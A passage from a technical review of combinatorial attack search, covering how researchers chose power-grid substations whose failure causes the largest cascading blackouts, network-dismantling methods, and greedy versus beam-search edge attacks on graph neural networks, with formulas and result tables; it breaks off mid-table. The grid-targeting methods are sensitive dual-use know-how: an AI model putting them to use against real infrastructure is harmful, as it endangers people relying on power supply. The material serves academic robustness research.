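simulations. In their main example, Zhu and colleagues kept 16 combinations per round, allowed every substation as a candidate, and searched for attacks on up to eight nodes. That takes 13,334 simulations, while the grid has about 730 billion groups of eight. The long candidate list turned out to be important. Node 94 is part of the best triple but is not among the 16 strongest single nodes, so a list of 16 candidates would have excluded it.

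On a smaller test grid with 57 substations, Zhu and colleagues compared the search with the true optimum. The search matched the optimum for attacks on one and two nodes and was slightly weaker for three to five. It misses the best triple only when every pair in that triple either falls outside the R combinations kept or needs a third node that is not on the candidate list. Because the shortfall was small, keeping several combinations usually finds an attack close to the best, even when it misses the best one.

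The example on the 118-bus grid also shows why it helps to keep more than one or two combinations. The table follows the combinations ranked first and third in each round:

| Nodes | Ranked first | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 38 |
| 2 | 17, 38 | 38, 69 |
| 3 | 17, 38, 94 | 38, 69, 94 |
| 4 | 17, 38, 69, 94 | 30, 38, 69, 94 |
| 5 | 17, 38, 69, 94, 103 | 30, 38, 69, 94, 103 |
| 6 | 7, 30, 38, 69, 94, 103 | 17, 38, 69, 94, 99, 103 |

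The best six-node attack extends the combination that ranked third in each of the five earlier rounds. It contains every node in the best five-node attack except node 17, plus nodes 7 and 30. A search that kept only two combinations per round could not have found it, because every combination that search built would have contained node 70 or node 23. The strongest extension of the best five-node attack ranked second. Zhu and colleagues give only the ranks for these larger attacks, so the top two may differ very little or even tie.

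These larger attacks aren't further evidence for partial nesting, because the search built each combination on the six-node list by adding a node to one from the five-node list. It would have missed any very strong group of six that contained no strong group of five. Only the exhaustive results, which cover up to three nodes, test the claim.

### The risk graph

The search is too slow for a real-time attack, and it requires the grid's tolerance, which an outsider is unlikely to know. Zhu and colleagues therefore condensed its results into a risk graph, which records how often substations appear together in strong attacks.

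Every substation that appears in a kept combination becomes a node of the risk graph, with a count of its appearances. Each combination of m substations then adds

2 / (m(m − 1))

to the weight of the link between every two of its members. A combination of m substations has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so it adds a total weight of 1 whatever its size. If nodes 17 and 38 appear together in one pair, one triple and one group of four, for example, their link gets a weight of 1 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.5. To reduce the dependence on the tolerance, Zhu and colleagues built 20 risk graphs, for tolerances from 1.05 to 2, and averaged them.

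An attacker with one target picks the substation with the highest count. An attacker with M targets picks the M substations that are all linked to one another in the risk graph and whose links have the largest total weight. These can be quite different from the substations that do the most damage alone. In the example with a tolerance of 1.2, node 38 appears in every combination of four or more nodes that the search kept, while node 70, the most damaging single node, appears in none of them.

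With up to about five targets, attacks based on the risk graph did almost as much damage on both test grids as attacks found by the search, and far more than attacks on the substations with the highest loads. With more targets, the damage at some point dropped sharply as targets were added. The risk graph records only pairs, so it can't show that four substations make a weak attack together if each pair among them appears in some strong attack.

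The damage from attacks on the most heavily loaded substations also dropped sharply as targets were added, but for a different reason. Removing the busiest substations can split the grid into several balanced parts after only a few rounds, and the cascade then stops quickly. An extra target can therefore protect part of the grid. This is another reason why adding targets to a strong small attack may not produce a strong large one.

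The journal version, *Revealing cascading failure vulnerability in power grids using risk-graph* (2014), added a test on the Polish transmission system. Zhu and colleagues again found that the risk graph produced much stronger attacks than choosing substations by load or number of links.

### Failures one after another

Zhu and colleagues later studied sequential attacks, in which the attacker waits between failures. After each failure, their simulation adjusted the power supply, recalculated the flows, and disconnected overloaded lines one at a time.

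Zhu and colleagues compared simultaneous and sequential attacks on a test grid with 39 substations and 46 lines. For each of the 1,035 pairs of lines, they computed the size of the blackout when both lines failed at once and when one failed after the other. The results were about equal for 85.6% of the pairs. The sequential attack was much stronger for 13.1%, and the simultaneous attack for 1.3%. The share that did much more damage in sequence grew when they extended the comparison to groups of three and four lines.

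A second study, *Resilience analysis of power grids under the sequential attack* (2014), also considered substations. Zhu and colleagues found many combinations that cause large blackouts when the targets are attacked in sequence, but that tests of simultaneous failure had missed. To choose targets, they replaced the risk graph with a sequential attack graph. The 2013 containment result doesn't automatically apply to such attacks, because it concerns sets. A longer sequence could include all the targets of a shorter one but hit them in a different order, with a different result.

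An attacker who waits can also observe the grid before choosing the next target. *Smart grid vulnerability under cascade-based sequential line-switching attacks* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2015) compared attackers who fixed all their targets in advance with attackers who chose each one during the attack. In simulated attacks on two to four lines, choosing during the attack was more effective.

### Fixed and recalculated orders

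Long before these studies, in 1963, Wollmer at the American research institute RAND looked for the link in a rail system whose removal would reduce capacity the most. Such a link later became known as the most-vital arc. Alderson, Brown and colleagues showed in *Sometimes There Is No "Most-Vital" Arc* (2013) that no simple rule of thumb finds this link, even when only the network's traffic capacity matters. Finding it takes as much work as solving the whole traffic problem, perhaps several times over.

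Network scientists study a related problem called network dismantling, or optimal percolation, in which the goal is to find the fewest nodes or edges whose removal breaks a network into small pieces. Removing them leaves the other nodes and edges unchanged, whereas in a cascading failure it can overload them.

Many methods give each node a score, such as its number of links, and remove the highest-scoring nodes first. A static method computes the scores once, on the intact network, while a dynamic or adaptive method recalculates them as the network shrinks. For example, if a node has five links and the attacker has already removed all five neighbours, removing that node would achieve nothing. A static method still ranks it highly, but an adaptive method scores it zero.

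Im and Kahng (2018), in *Dismantling efficiency and network fractality*, write that recalculation improves results on many networks, but that individually important nodes may still be unimportant as a set. They also found that the choice of method can reverse a comparison between networks. One method broke up a map of the World Wide Web with fewer removals than a map of the internet's physical networks, while another needed fewer removals for the internet map. A network may therefore seem robust only because the search method was unsuited to it.

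*Robustness and resilience of complex networks*, a review by Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2024), found no method that was best on all networks. It scored the best result on each network as 100, with higher scores being worse. On nine biological networks, GDM, which fixes its whole removal order at the start, averaged 109. FINDER, which recalculates the order as nodes are removed, averaged 111, and Min-Sum, which also recalculates, averaged 134. GDM and FINDER both use GNNs to choose the nodes to remove. Recalculating therefore doesn't guarantee a better attack, because the quality of the score used to rank nodes also matters.

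Artime and colleagues also point out that researchers pursue different goals. Some want the smallest set whose removal breaks up the network, and others want the largest piece to shrink as fast as possible from the first removal on. These goals can conflict. A good chain, in which every stage does a lot of damage, serves the second goal, but only the final set matters for the first.

### Dismantling sets as a whole

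The clearest evidence against ranking nodes individually comes from *Network dismantling* (Braunstein, Dall'Asta and colleagues, 2016), which presents the Min-Sum method. Min-Sum relies on the fact that a network without loops is easy to break up. Removing at most one in every C + 1 nodes is enough to cut such a network into pieces of at most C nodes. On a large random network, almost all the removals are therefore needed to destroy the loops.

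Min-Sum first looks for the smallest set of nodes whose removal destroys every loop. It passes messages between neighbouring nodes, so the choice at each node depends on the choices elsewhere. It then cuts the remaining branches into small pieces. Finally, it puts back any nodes that don't enlarge the largest piece too much.

Braunstein and colleagues tested the method on a random network with 78,125 nodes and an average of 3.5 links per node, where the goal was to leave no piece larger than 1,000 nodes. They ran Min-Sum 1,000 times with different random tie-breaking and obtained 1,000 loop-destroying sets of nearly the same size. They then counted how often each node appeared. If good sets were simply collections of good nodes, removing the most frequent nodes first should have worked at least as well as the sets themselves. It worked worse:

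| Method | Nodes removed |
|---|---|
| Estimated optimum | 17.5% |
| Min-Sum | 17.8% |
| Most frequent nodes in the Min-Sum sets | 20.1% |
| Eigenvector centrality, recalculated | 20.2% |
| Collective influence, recalculated | 20.6% |

The last two rows are scores based on a node's position in the network. Eigenvector centrality is high for nodes whose neighbours also score highly, and collective influence combines the number of links a node has with the numbers for nodes a few steps away. Braunstein and colleagues concluded that dismantling a network is "intrinsically collective", so it makes sense to call a set of nodes good, but not the individual nodes in it.

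The nodes that appear most often in the best attack sets can make a poor set together. Suppose a network consists of two separate rings, one with three nodes and one with ten. To break both rings, an attacker has to remove one node from each, and any node in each ring will do. Each node in the small ring therefore appears in a third of the best sets, and each node in the large ring in only a tenth. The two most frequent nodes are both in the small ring, so removing them leaves the large ring intact.

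In this example, the best attacks still form a chain. Removing any one node destroys one loop, and adding any node from the other ring destroys the second. A greedy attacker who recalculates would find both. The result for the most frequent nodes is therefore evidence against ranking nodes individually, but not against containment. The results for the two recalculated scores are more relevant, because attacks based on these scores form a chain and needed at least 13% more nodes than Min-Sum. But they show only that these two chains are worse than Min-Sum, and a better score might produce a better chain.

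Braunstein and colleagues also found that any two of the 1,000 sets, which were almost equal in quality, shared 82% of their nodes on average. This makes strict nesting hard to test on a large network. If a program finds one best set for each size and the larger doesn't contain the smaller, that may be only because the program happened to pick those two from many near-equal solutions.

The last stage of Min-Sum corrects earlier choices by putting some removed nodes back, whereas a greedy attack on a GNN normally can't correct its choices. On a Twitter network of 532,000 nodes, this stage reduced the number of removals by 20% for Min-Sum, to 3.4% of the network, and by 32% for collective influence. On the nine biological networks in the review by Artime and colleagues, it improved Min-Sum's average score from 134 to 117. So even a method that plans its set as a whole can include many nodes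 it doesn't need, especially in real networks, which have more short loops than random ones.

### Removing edges instead of nodes

Choosing the smallest dismantling set of nodes is NP-hard, but choosing edges is much easier. Cirigliano, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *Criticality and universality in network dismantling*, explain why for large random networks. The best way to break up such a network by removing edges is to destroy all its loops first. A network without loops that has N nodes in c connected pieces always has N − c edges. If the network starts with E edges, the attacker therefore has to remove

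E − (N − c)

of them, whichever ones they are. Each removal of an edge on a loop brings the attacker one step closer, so a greedy attacker can't make a wrong choice as long as each edge still lies on a loop when its turn comes. On a random network with four links per node on average, this takes about 51% of the edges.

Cirigliano and colleagues score each edge by how much it contributes to loops, remove the highest-scoring edge, then recalculate the scores. They show that, to a close approximation, this removal reduces a standard measure of the network's robustness more than any other would. Other adaptive methods that destroy loops must remove the same share of edges to dismantle a very large network, although the network weakens differently along the way. Most dismantling methods are also greedy and make one removal at a time.

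The greedy attacker still needs the right way to score edges. Removing an edge on a loop never disconnects anything, because the rest of the loop still joins its two ends. In simulations by Cirigliano and colleagues, the largest connected piece stayed almost whole until the loops were gone, then fell apart abruptly. An attacker who scored each edge by how many nodes its removal immediately cut off would give every edge on a loop a zero and cut off small side branches instead.

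## The test on a graph neural network and the attacks built on it

Fang and colleagues took the observation about strong combinations from the journal version of the power-grid study, checked it on one paper in the Cora citation network, and used it to design a beam search. Each of their evasion attacks has a single target. The attacks only add links, because earlier research had found that adding links does more damage than removing them.

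### Link noise

An attacker can search combinations faster by first discarding links that are unlikely to help. Fang and colleagues do this with a score they call link noise, which is high when the new neighbour's predicted class differs from the target's and the GCN gives that neighbour a lot of weight.

The attacker trains a GCN as a surrogate and records the probability p_v(i) that it gives to each class i for each node v. The dissimilarity between the target u and a candidate v is the cross-entropy of their class probabilities:

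DIS(u, v) = −Σ_i p_u(i) · log p_v(i).

The link noise is then

noise(u, v) = DIS(u, v) / √(d_v + 1).

As before, d_v is the candidate's degree plus one, to count the new link. The new neighbour's full weight in a GCN also depends on the target's degree, but that is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the surrogate gives the target a 90% probability of A. Four candidates would score as follows:

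| Candidate's probability of A | Candidate's links | Dissimilarity | Link noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 4.15 | 2.39 |
| 1% | 9 | 4.15 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 1 | 1.47 | 0.85 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

The best candidate is one that the surrogate confidently assigns to the wrong class and that has few other links. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so extreme confidence can greatly increase the dissimilarity. If the first candidate's probability of A fell from 1% to 0.1%, its dissimilarity would rise from 4.15 to 6.22.

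Link noise is quick to compute because the attacker runs the surrogate once and then does only a short calculation per candidate. But it is calculated for each link separately on the original graph, so it can't capture how two false neighbours interact.

### From a ranking to a beam search

Fang and colleagues based three attacks on this score. NGA (noise-based greedy attack) adds the Δ links with the most noise. Despite the "greedy" in its name, it never updates the scores after adding a link, so it resembles the static methods of network dismantling. Its attacks of different sizes always form a chain, regardless of how effective they are.

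NMA (noise and margin-based attack) uses noise only to shortlist 5Δ links. It then adds links from the shortlist greedily, like Nettack, but scores them by the probability drop instead of the margin.

NMAB, the "boost" version of NMA, is a beam search:

1. Make a shortlist of the 10Δ links with the most noise, and compute the probability drop for each of them alone.
2. Save the 3Δ most damaging links on a list of single links. Keep the ten most damaging as the first partial attacks.
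3. Join every partial attack to every link on the list of single links, and compute the probability drop for each combination.
4. Keep the ten best combinations and return to step 3, until they have Δ links. Use the best one.

For a target with a budget of four, NMAB shortlists 40 links, saves 12 single links, and tests up to 120 combinations in each later round. It uses the search that Zhu and colleagues designed for power grids, but applies a noise filter first.

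NMAB can recover from a misleading first choice if a better starting link is among the ten it keeps. It has little chance of finding links that do damage only together, because every link it adds must be among the 3Δ that do the most damage alone. On the power grid, a list this short would have excluded a member of the best triple.

### Node 422

Fang and colleagues justified the beam search with a test on one target, node 422 in Cora. They considered only links on NMA's shortlist and ranked single links, pairs and triples by their probability drop. The table lists the ten strongest attacks of each size, with each link named by the node at its other end:

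| Rank | One link | Drop | Two links | Drop | Three links | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1669 | 0.3245 | 1669, 2167 | 0.4459 | 1669, 2167, 2259 | 0.4742 |
| 2 | 2167 | 0.3202 | 1669, 2259 | 0.4452 | 1669, 2168, 2259 | 0.4739 |
| 3 | 2259 | 0.3181 | 1669, 2168 | 0.4443 | 1281, 1669, 2167 | 0.4733 |
| 4 | 2168 | 0.3135 | 2167, 2259 | 0.4439 | 1281, 1669, 2259 | 0.4733 |
| 5 | 1281 | 0.3057 | 2168, 2259 | 0.4424 | 1281, 1669, 2168 | 0.4731 |
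| 6 | 234 | 0.2908 | 1281, 1669 | 0.4417 | 1669, 2167, 2168 | 0.4730 |
| 7 | 697 | 0.2899 | 1281, 2167 | 0.4401 | 1281, 2167, 2259 | 0.4728 |
| 8 | 535 | 0.2563 | 1281, 2259 | 0.4397 | 1281, 2168, 2259 | 0.4725 |
| 9 | 342 | 0.2548 | 1281, 2168 | 0.4388 | 234, 1669, 2167 | 0.4725 |
| 10 | 2404 | 0.2527 | 2167, 2168 | 0.4383 | 2167, 2168, 2259 | 0.4724 |

Within the shortlist, even strict nesting holds for attacks up to size three, so a beam search couldn't improve on a greedy one. NMA would therefore do just as well as NMAB on the example that Fang and colleagues used to motivate NMAB.

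Partial nesting also holds, but partly because the test is so small. With a budget of three, NMA's usual shortlist has 15 links. About 90% of all pairs from 15 links contain at least one of the ten best single links, so the fact that all ten of the best pairs do is very weak evidence of nesting. The result for triples is more informative, because only 24% of all triples would contain one of the ten best pairs.

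The ten best pairs are the ten that can be made from the five best single links. Nine of the ten best triples also come from those five. An attacker who ranked the links once by individual damage, then took the top one, two or three, would have found the best attack of each size. On the power grid, by contrast, the three most damaging single substations are not the best triple.

### Nearly independent effects

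This pattern suggests that the links act almost independently, although their combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Links 1669 and 2167 lower the true class's probability by 0.3245 and 0.3202 individually, but by only 0.4459 together. However, the drop can't be larger than the probability the true class started with. The drops for node 422 level off just below 0.48, as they would if the true class started at about that probability.

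A better scale for adding effects is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which has no floor. Fang and colleagues don't give the starting probability for node 422, but a value of 0.482 fits their results well:

| Links added | Probability drop | Remaining probability | Log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.482 | −0.07 | |
| 1669 | 0.3245 | 0.158 | −1.68 | −1.60 |
| 1669, 2167 | 0.4459 | 0.036 | −3.28 | −1.61 |
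| 1669, 2167, 2259 | 0.4742 | 0.008 | −4.85 | −1.56 |

On this assumption, each link lowers the log-odds by about the same amount, regardless of which links are already there. Other pairs fit too. For example, links 2168 and 1281 lower the log-odds by 1.52 and 1.47 separately, and by 3.03 together. But the starting value is a guess chosen to fit the data. If the true value were 0.49, the three changes would shrink from about 1.58 to 1.06, so the effects would overlap more.

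The table shows one clear interaction, between links 2167 and 2168. The sum of their individual drops would make them the fifth-best pair, but they come last. Of the triples drawn from the five best links, only {1281, 2167, 2168}, which also contains this pair, is missing from the top ten. The two links seem to partly duplicate each other's effect, though not enough to change the best attack of any size.

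The first and tenth best triples are only 0.0018 apart, so retraining the surrogate with a different random start could easily change the order. These small differences may not matter to an attacker either. If the starting probability was about 0.48, any of the ten best pairs would leave the true class with less than 5%. The most likely of Cora's seven classes must have at least 14%, so the model would already misclassify the node before the third link is added.

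The test therefore gives one easy example in which the containment claim holds. It covers one target and at most three links, all of which had been shortlisted as individually promising using the noise score. A link that has little effect alone but a large effect in combination with others might not have been shortlisted.

### A thousand targets per dataset

Fang and colleagues ran their main experiment on the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. Pubmed is the largest, with 19,717 nodes. They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test nodes in each network, each with a budget equal to the node's degree, and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

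They attacked three models. SGC is the simplified GCN that Nettack uses as its surrogate. GAT, or graph attention network, learns how much weight to give each neighbour instead of calculating the weight from the degrees. For comparison, they also ran Nettack, restricted to changing links, and two gradient attacks. FGA is the basic fast gradient attack, and SGA considers only links to nodes in the target's second most likely class. The table gives the attack success rates:

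| Dataset and model | Nettack | FGA | SGA | NGA | NMA | NMAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 90.4% | 90.3% | 85.4% | 74.7% | 93.6% | 96.8% |
| Cora, SGC | 92.8% | 81.8% | 82.4% | 67.5% | 87.4% | 91.7% |
| Cora, GAT | 73.9% | 54.7% | 58.7% | 46.3% | 60.8% | 65.8% |
| Citeseer, GCN | 83.4% | 88.4% | 66.9% | 62.2% | 93.4% | 95.3% |
| Citeseer, SGC | 86.1% | 85.3% | 67.2% | 68.5% | 87.8% | 90.7% |
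| Citeseer, GAT | 65.0% | 51.6% | 47.1% | 60.2% | 63.7% | 67.0% |
| Pubmed, GCN | 96.8% | 97.7% | 96.0% | 90.7% | 98.0% | 98.4% |
| Pubmed, SGC | 98.7% | 96.3% | 95.5% | 87.5% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| Pubmed, GAT | 91.1% | 90.1% | 85.1% | 74.3% | 88.7% | 89.5% |

NMAB had the best average rank over the nine rows (1.67), followed by Nettack (2.22) and NMA (3.00). NMAB beat Nettack in five rows and lost in four. It beat NMA in every row, by 0.4 to 5.0 percentage points.

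NGA was usually the weakest attack, although ranking the links once would have been enough for node 422. That ranking used each link's actual probability drop, while NGA ranks links by a noise score. NGA's poor results may therefore come more from errors in that score than from interactions between links. An attack that ranked links once by their actual drops would distinguish between the two explanations, but Fang and colleagues didn't include one.

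### Shortlists and surrogates

NMAB's advantage over NMA casts some doubt on the strict form of the containment claim. If every target behaved like node 422, a greedy search would already find the best attack on the surrogate, and a beam search with the same shortlist could not improve on it. Either the best attacks on many targets are not nested, or NMAB did better for some other reason.

NMAB may do better than NMA because its shortlist is twice as long. When the target has a single link, the budget is one, so neither attack builds combinations. In that case NMA tries five links and NMAB tries ten, so any advantage for NMAB comes from the extra five. For larger budgets, the longer list and the wider beam both contribute, and their separate effects can't be determined from the success rates.

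Another experiment by Fang and colleagues suggests that the shortlist matters a good deal. They replaced cross-entropy in the noise score with two other measures of dissimilarity and attacked a GCN again. The shortlists based on Euclidean distance were clearly worse for NMA, and there NMAB's advantage grew:

| Dataset | Shortlist by | NMA | NMAB | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Cross-entropy | 94.8% | 97.5% | 2.7 |
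| Cora | Euclidean distance | 86.5% | 94.6% | 8.1 |
| Citeseer | Cross-entropy | 91.4% | 93.6% | 2.2 |
| Citeseer | Euclidean distance | 80.7% | 91.7% | 11.0 |
| Pubmed | Cross-entropy | 97.6% | 97.8% | 0.2 |
| Pubmed | Euclidean distance | 89.4% | 93.1% | 3.7 |

A beam search can use only the links on its shortlist. If a poor score leaves good links off the list, doubling the list brings some of them back. That would explain why NMAB gained most where the score was worst, and why it gained almost nothing on Pubmed when the score was good.

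Fang and colleagues also ran NMA with a shortlist of 10Δ, which is the fair comparison, but they reported the result only in a chart. They write that longer shortlists helped in most cases, but that NMA became unstable on Citeseer at the longest setting, perhaps because it made a poor choice early. If so, some targets on Citeseer need more than a greedy search, because if the best attacks were nested, giving a greedy attacker more links to choose from could never weaken its attack, at least as measured on the surrogate.

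The comparison with Nettack has a different problem. Nettack uses an SGC surrogate to plan its attack and NMAB uses a GCN, and each tended to do best when the target was the same type of model as its surrogate. NMAB did better on all three datasets when the target was a GCN, while Nettack did better on two of the three when it was an SGC. Against GAT, which resembles neither surrogate as closely, Nettack averaged 76.7% and NMAB 74.1%. Nettack's changes also had to pass its test for being unnoticeable, and NMAB has no equivalent test.

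The results still support the noise score as a filter. NMA considers a small fraction of the links that Nettack does, but in seven of the nine comparisons it did better than Nettack or came within about five percentage points of it. The two exceptions were SGC and GAT on Cora.

### The neighbours that the attacks chose

On Cora, the nodes that NMA and NMAB linked to their targets had average degrees of 1.7 and 1.9, less than half the average for the network. The surrogate assigned them to their predicted classes with almost 100% confidence. Fang and colleagues concluded that successful attacks favour low-degree nodes with high confidence. That may well be true, but their shortlist contains only links with high noise scores, and the score is higher for nodes with low degree and confident predictions. The attacks therefore had little opportunity to choose other kinds of nodes.

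Their finding about classes is less circular, because the noise score doesn't single out one wrong class. On Cora, none of the new neighbours belonged to the target's own class, and only about 31% belonged to its second most likely class. SGA considers only new neighbours from that second class, so it leaves out many of the links that the other attacks added. The 31% is still higher than the 17% that an even split over the six wrong classes would give.

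### Search costs

Fang and colleagues measured how long each attack took per target. The table also gives the number of links or combinations that each attack has to score, in general and for a target with four links in Cora:

| Attack | Number scored | With four links in Cora | Seconds on Cora | Seconds on Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGA | Δ, from one ranking | 4 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| SGA | Δ × nodes in the second most likely class | Varies | 0.022 | 0.287 |
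| FGA | Δ × all nodes | 9,940 | 0.103 | 18.016 |
| NMA | Δ × 5Δ | 80 | 0.237 | 1.431 |
| Nettack | Δ × all nodes | 9,940 | 0.880 | 30.852 |
| NMAB | 10Δ + 3Δ × 10 × (Δ − 1) | 400 | 1.226 | 7.294 |

(The count for NGA leaves out the initial ranking, which covers every node but requires only one run of the surrogate.)

NMAB took about five times as long as NMA, as expected from these counts. On Cora it was also slower than Nettack despite scoring far fewer attacks, probably because Nettack's simpler surrogate allows a quick update for each candidate. NMAB was four times faster than Nettack on Pubmed, which has eight times as many nodes as Cora. Nettack has to score eight times as many links per round there, while the number for NMAB stays the same.

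The timings also show that a much larger containment test is practical. If NMAB scores roughly 400 attacks in 1.2 seconds, it could score all 3.1 million possible pairs of links for one target in Cora in less than three hours. Such a test could cover dozens of targets without a shortlist, and would show how often the best pair leaves out the best single link.

### Beam search in other graph attacks

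Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023) also used beam search on graphs, without relying on the power-grid result, in *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*. They attacked GNNs that count small patterns in a graph, such as triangles or rings of four nodes. The attacker flips edges to make the model's count as wrong as possible. Since a flip can also change the true count, the attack recalculates the true count for each flip from the small part of the graph around the flipped edge.

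In some experiments, every flip had to leave the true count unchanged. Campi and colleagues used graphs with 30 nodes and 435 possible flips. On average, about 205 of these preserved the number of triangles, and 89 preserved the number of four-node rings. Greedy search is riskier under this rule, because the strongest flip may leave few permitted flips for the next step. They kept ten partial attacks in the restricted experiments but only one in the unrestricted ones. The attacks often succeeded, even against models that can in theory count these patterns exactly. But because the beam width changed along with the rules, it is unclear how much the wider beam contributed.

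In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared attacks with and without beam search. Their attack, UGCA, changes a model's confidence in a prediction without changing the predicted class. For example, a fraudster might lower a model's confidence that an account is fraudulent from 99% to 60%, so that the system no longer blocks it automatically. The researchers measured the damage by the calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

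A greedy attacker easily gets stuck here, because the flip that lowers the confidence most may also change the predicted class, which the attack is meant to avoid. UGCA therefore uses gradients to estimate how each flip would affect both the confidence and the gap between the two most likely classes, and ranks flips lower if they would probably reverse the two. If the class changes anyway, the attack tries to restore it in the next step. Beam search keeps several altered graphs, so that one dead end doesn't stop the attack.

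Dang and colleagues tested these parts on eight datasets and nine methods of calibrating a model. Outside the Reddit dataset, where all the errors were about 1% or less, adding beam search to the other parts raised the calibration error in 60 of 63 cases. The size of the effect varied a lot. The table compares two calibration methods. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by one fitted number, and DCGC adjusts the weights of the edges:

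| Dataset | Temperature scaling, without beam search | With beam search | DCGC, without beam search | With beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 6.1% | 10.0% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Cora | 7.1% | 8.9% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Photo | 3.4% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Pubmed | 7.4% | 13.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |

Part of the gain may come from checking more flips, as with NMAB's longer shortlist. With a width of one, UGCA takes the flip that the gradients rank first. With a width of five, it computes the actual confidence after each of up to 25 flips per round and continues from the best graphs. This corrects errors in the gradients as well as keeping alternatives open. A greedy version that tested several flips before choosing one would show how much each contributes. The benefit may also be smaller in an ordinary attack, where changing the predicted class is the goal rather than a dead end.

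Dang and colleagues limited both the beam width and the number of flips to five. In a direct comparison, UGCA took 9.5 seconds and FGA took 4.9. They argue that the extra time is negligible on large graphs, but by their own formula the beam width multiplies the number of gradient computations, which take the most time.

Neither study varied the beam width systematically. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) reports one of the few such tests, though on models for tabular data rather than graphs. With a limit of 30 on the cost of the changes, widths of 1, 10 and 100 gave success rates of 56.6%, 56.0% and 56.5%, so the wider searches took longer without succeeding more often.

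Beam search may not be the best alternative when greedy search falls short. In *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2022) changed edges to mislead programs that schedule jobs, plan routes or choose sets. They compared beam search with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a change that weakens the attack, especially early on, so that it can escape a poor combination. Simulated annealing did better in 30 of 36 comparisons, and beam search in four. The differences were mostly small. Against one scheduling program with 50 jobs, for example, beam search lengthened the schedule by 12% and simulated annealing by 14%.

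## When the best large attack contains the best small one

If the best attack of each size contains the best smaller ones, beam search and simulated annealing can't beat a greedy attack (ties aside). The best attacks always nest this way in the simplest GCN. The proof requires that the model has one layer, the attacker only adds links at the target, and only one rival class matters.

### A chain that provably exists

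For each node v, let s_v be its score for the true class minus its score for the rival class, computed from v's own features and the learned weights. A negative s_v favours the rival. In a one-layer GCN, the margin of the target u is the sum of s_v/√(d_u d_v) over u and its neighbours.

Suppose the attacker links u to a set S of k new neighbours. The target's d_u rises by k, and each new neighbour's d_v rises by one. In terms of the values of d before the attack, the new margin is

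s_u/(d_u + k) + [ P + Σ_{v∈S} s_v/√(d_v + 1) ] / √(d_u + k),

where P is the sum of s_v/√d_v over the original neighbours. For a given k, the attacker's choice affects only the sum over S. That sum has one number per new neighbour, and no number depends on which other neighbours the attacker adds. The best attack with k links therefore uses the k candidates with the lowest numbers, and the best attack with k + 1 links uses the same candidates plus the next one on the list.

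For example, take a target with two links, s_u = 1.2 and P = 1.5, and three candidates:

| Candidate | s_v | Links before the attack | s_v/√(d_v + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | 2 | −1.00 |
| B | −2.4 | 7 | −0.80 |
| C | −0.9 | 2 | −0.45 |

The margin starts at 1.27. It falls to 0.55 with A, to 0.11 with A and B, and to −0.11 with all three, which changes the model's answer. B's features favour the rival more than A's do, but A comes first because it has fewer links.

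### Removals and second layers

The proof fails if the attacker can also remove links, because attacks of the same size then leave the target with different numbers of neighbours. The earlier averaging model is enough to show the effect. Suppose the target scores 1, its two neighbours score 6 each, and every available false neighbour scores −2:

| Flips | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 4.33 |
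| Add one | 2.75 |
| Remove one | 3.50 |
| Add two | 1.80 |
| Add one and remove one | 1.67 |
| Remove two | 1.00 |

The best single flip is an addition, but the best pair consists of two removals. As the average falls, a neighbour with a score of 6 lies further above it, so removing that neighbour helps the attack more, while a false neighbour with a score of −2 lies closer to the average.

With a second layer, the best large attack may not contain the best small one, even if the attacker only adds links. In Nettack's two-layer surrogate, a new neighbour affects the target through its own features and through those of its neighbours. Part of the effect of the new neighbour's own features passes through the target in both layers, and this part shrinks as the target gains links. The effect of its neighbours' features doesn't shrink in this way.

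Take a target with two links and three candidates, X, Y and Z, in separate parts of the graph, also with two links each. X has s = −4 and neutral neighbours. Y and Z are neutral themselves, but each has two neighbours with s = −3.8 and three links. The table gives the contribution of each new link to the margin, leaving out a factor of 1/√d_u that is the same for all three:

| Candidate | If the attacker adds one link | If the attacker adds two links |
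|---|---|---|
| X | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| Y or Z | −0.95 | −0.95 |

X is the best single link, but Y and Z are the best pair, at −1.90 compared with −1.85 for X and Y. So strict nesting can fail even in the model that Nettack uses to plan its attacks, with one rival class and exact scores. But the greedy attacker loses very little here.

### Changing features instead of links

Changes to features leave the graph alone, so every weight in the sum over neighbours stays the same. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, found the best attack of this kind for a GCN without nonlinear functions, whatever its number of layers. Their attacker can change each feature by any amount, as long as the squares of all the changes add up to no more than a budget γ. The goal is to shift the model's output as far as possible. The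 best change to feature j of node i is

√γ · p_i · w_j.

Here p_i is proportional to √d_i, so nodes with many links get larger changes. The numbers w_j describe the combination of features that the learned weights respond to most strongly. The graph alone determines p, and the weights alone determine w, which is why Mafi and colleagues call the result a separation principle. The budget appears only in √γ, so an attacker with four times the budget makes the same changes at twice the size.

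This attack changes many features a little, so it has no small set of flips for a larger attack to contain. But many datasets record only whether a word is present, so the attacker has to flip whole features. Mafi and colleagues also derived a version for one target and one fixed rival class. In that version, the effect of changing a feature is the size of the change times a fixed number, which depends on the node and the feature but not on the other changes. Each word flip therefore has a fixed effect, and the best k flips are the k that individually help the attacker most. Under these simplifications, strict nesting holds for any number of word flips.

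They tested this attack on an ordinary two-layer GCN, with 40 targets and five training runs. The attacker changed only the target's own words:

| Words flipped, Cora | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking | 13.0% | 17.5% | 20.0% | 22.0% | 23.0% |
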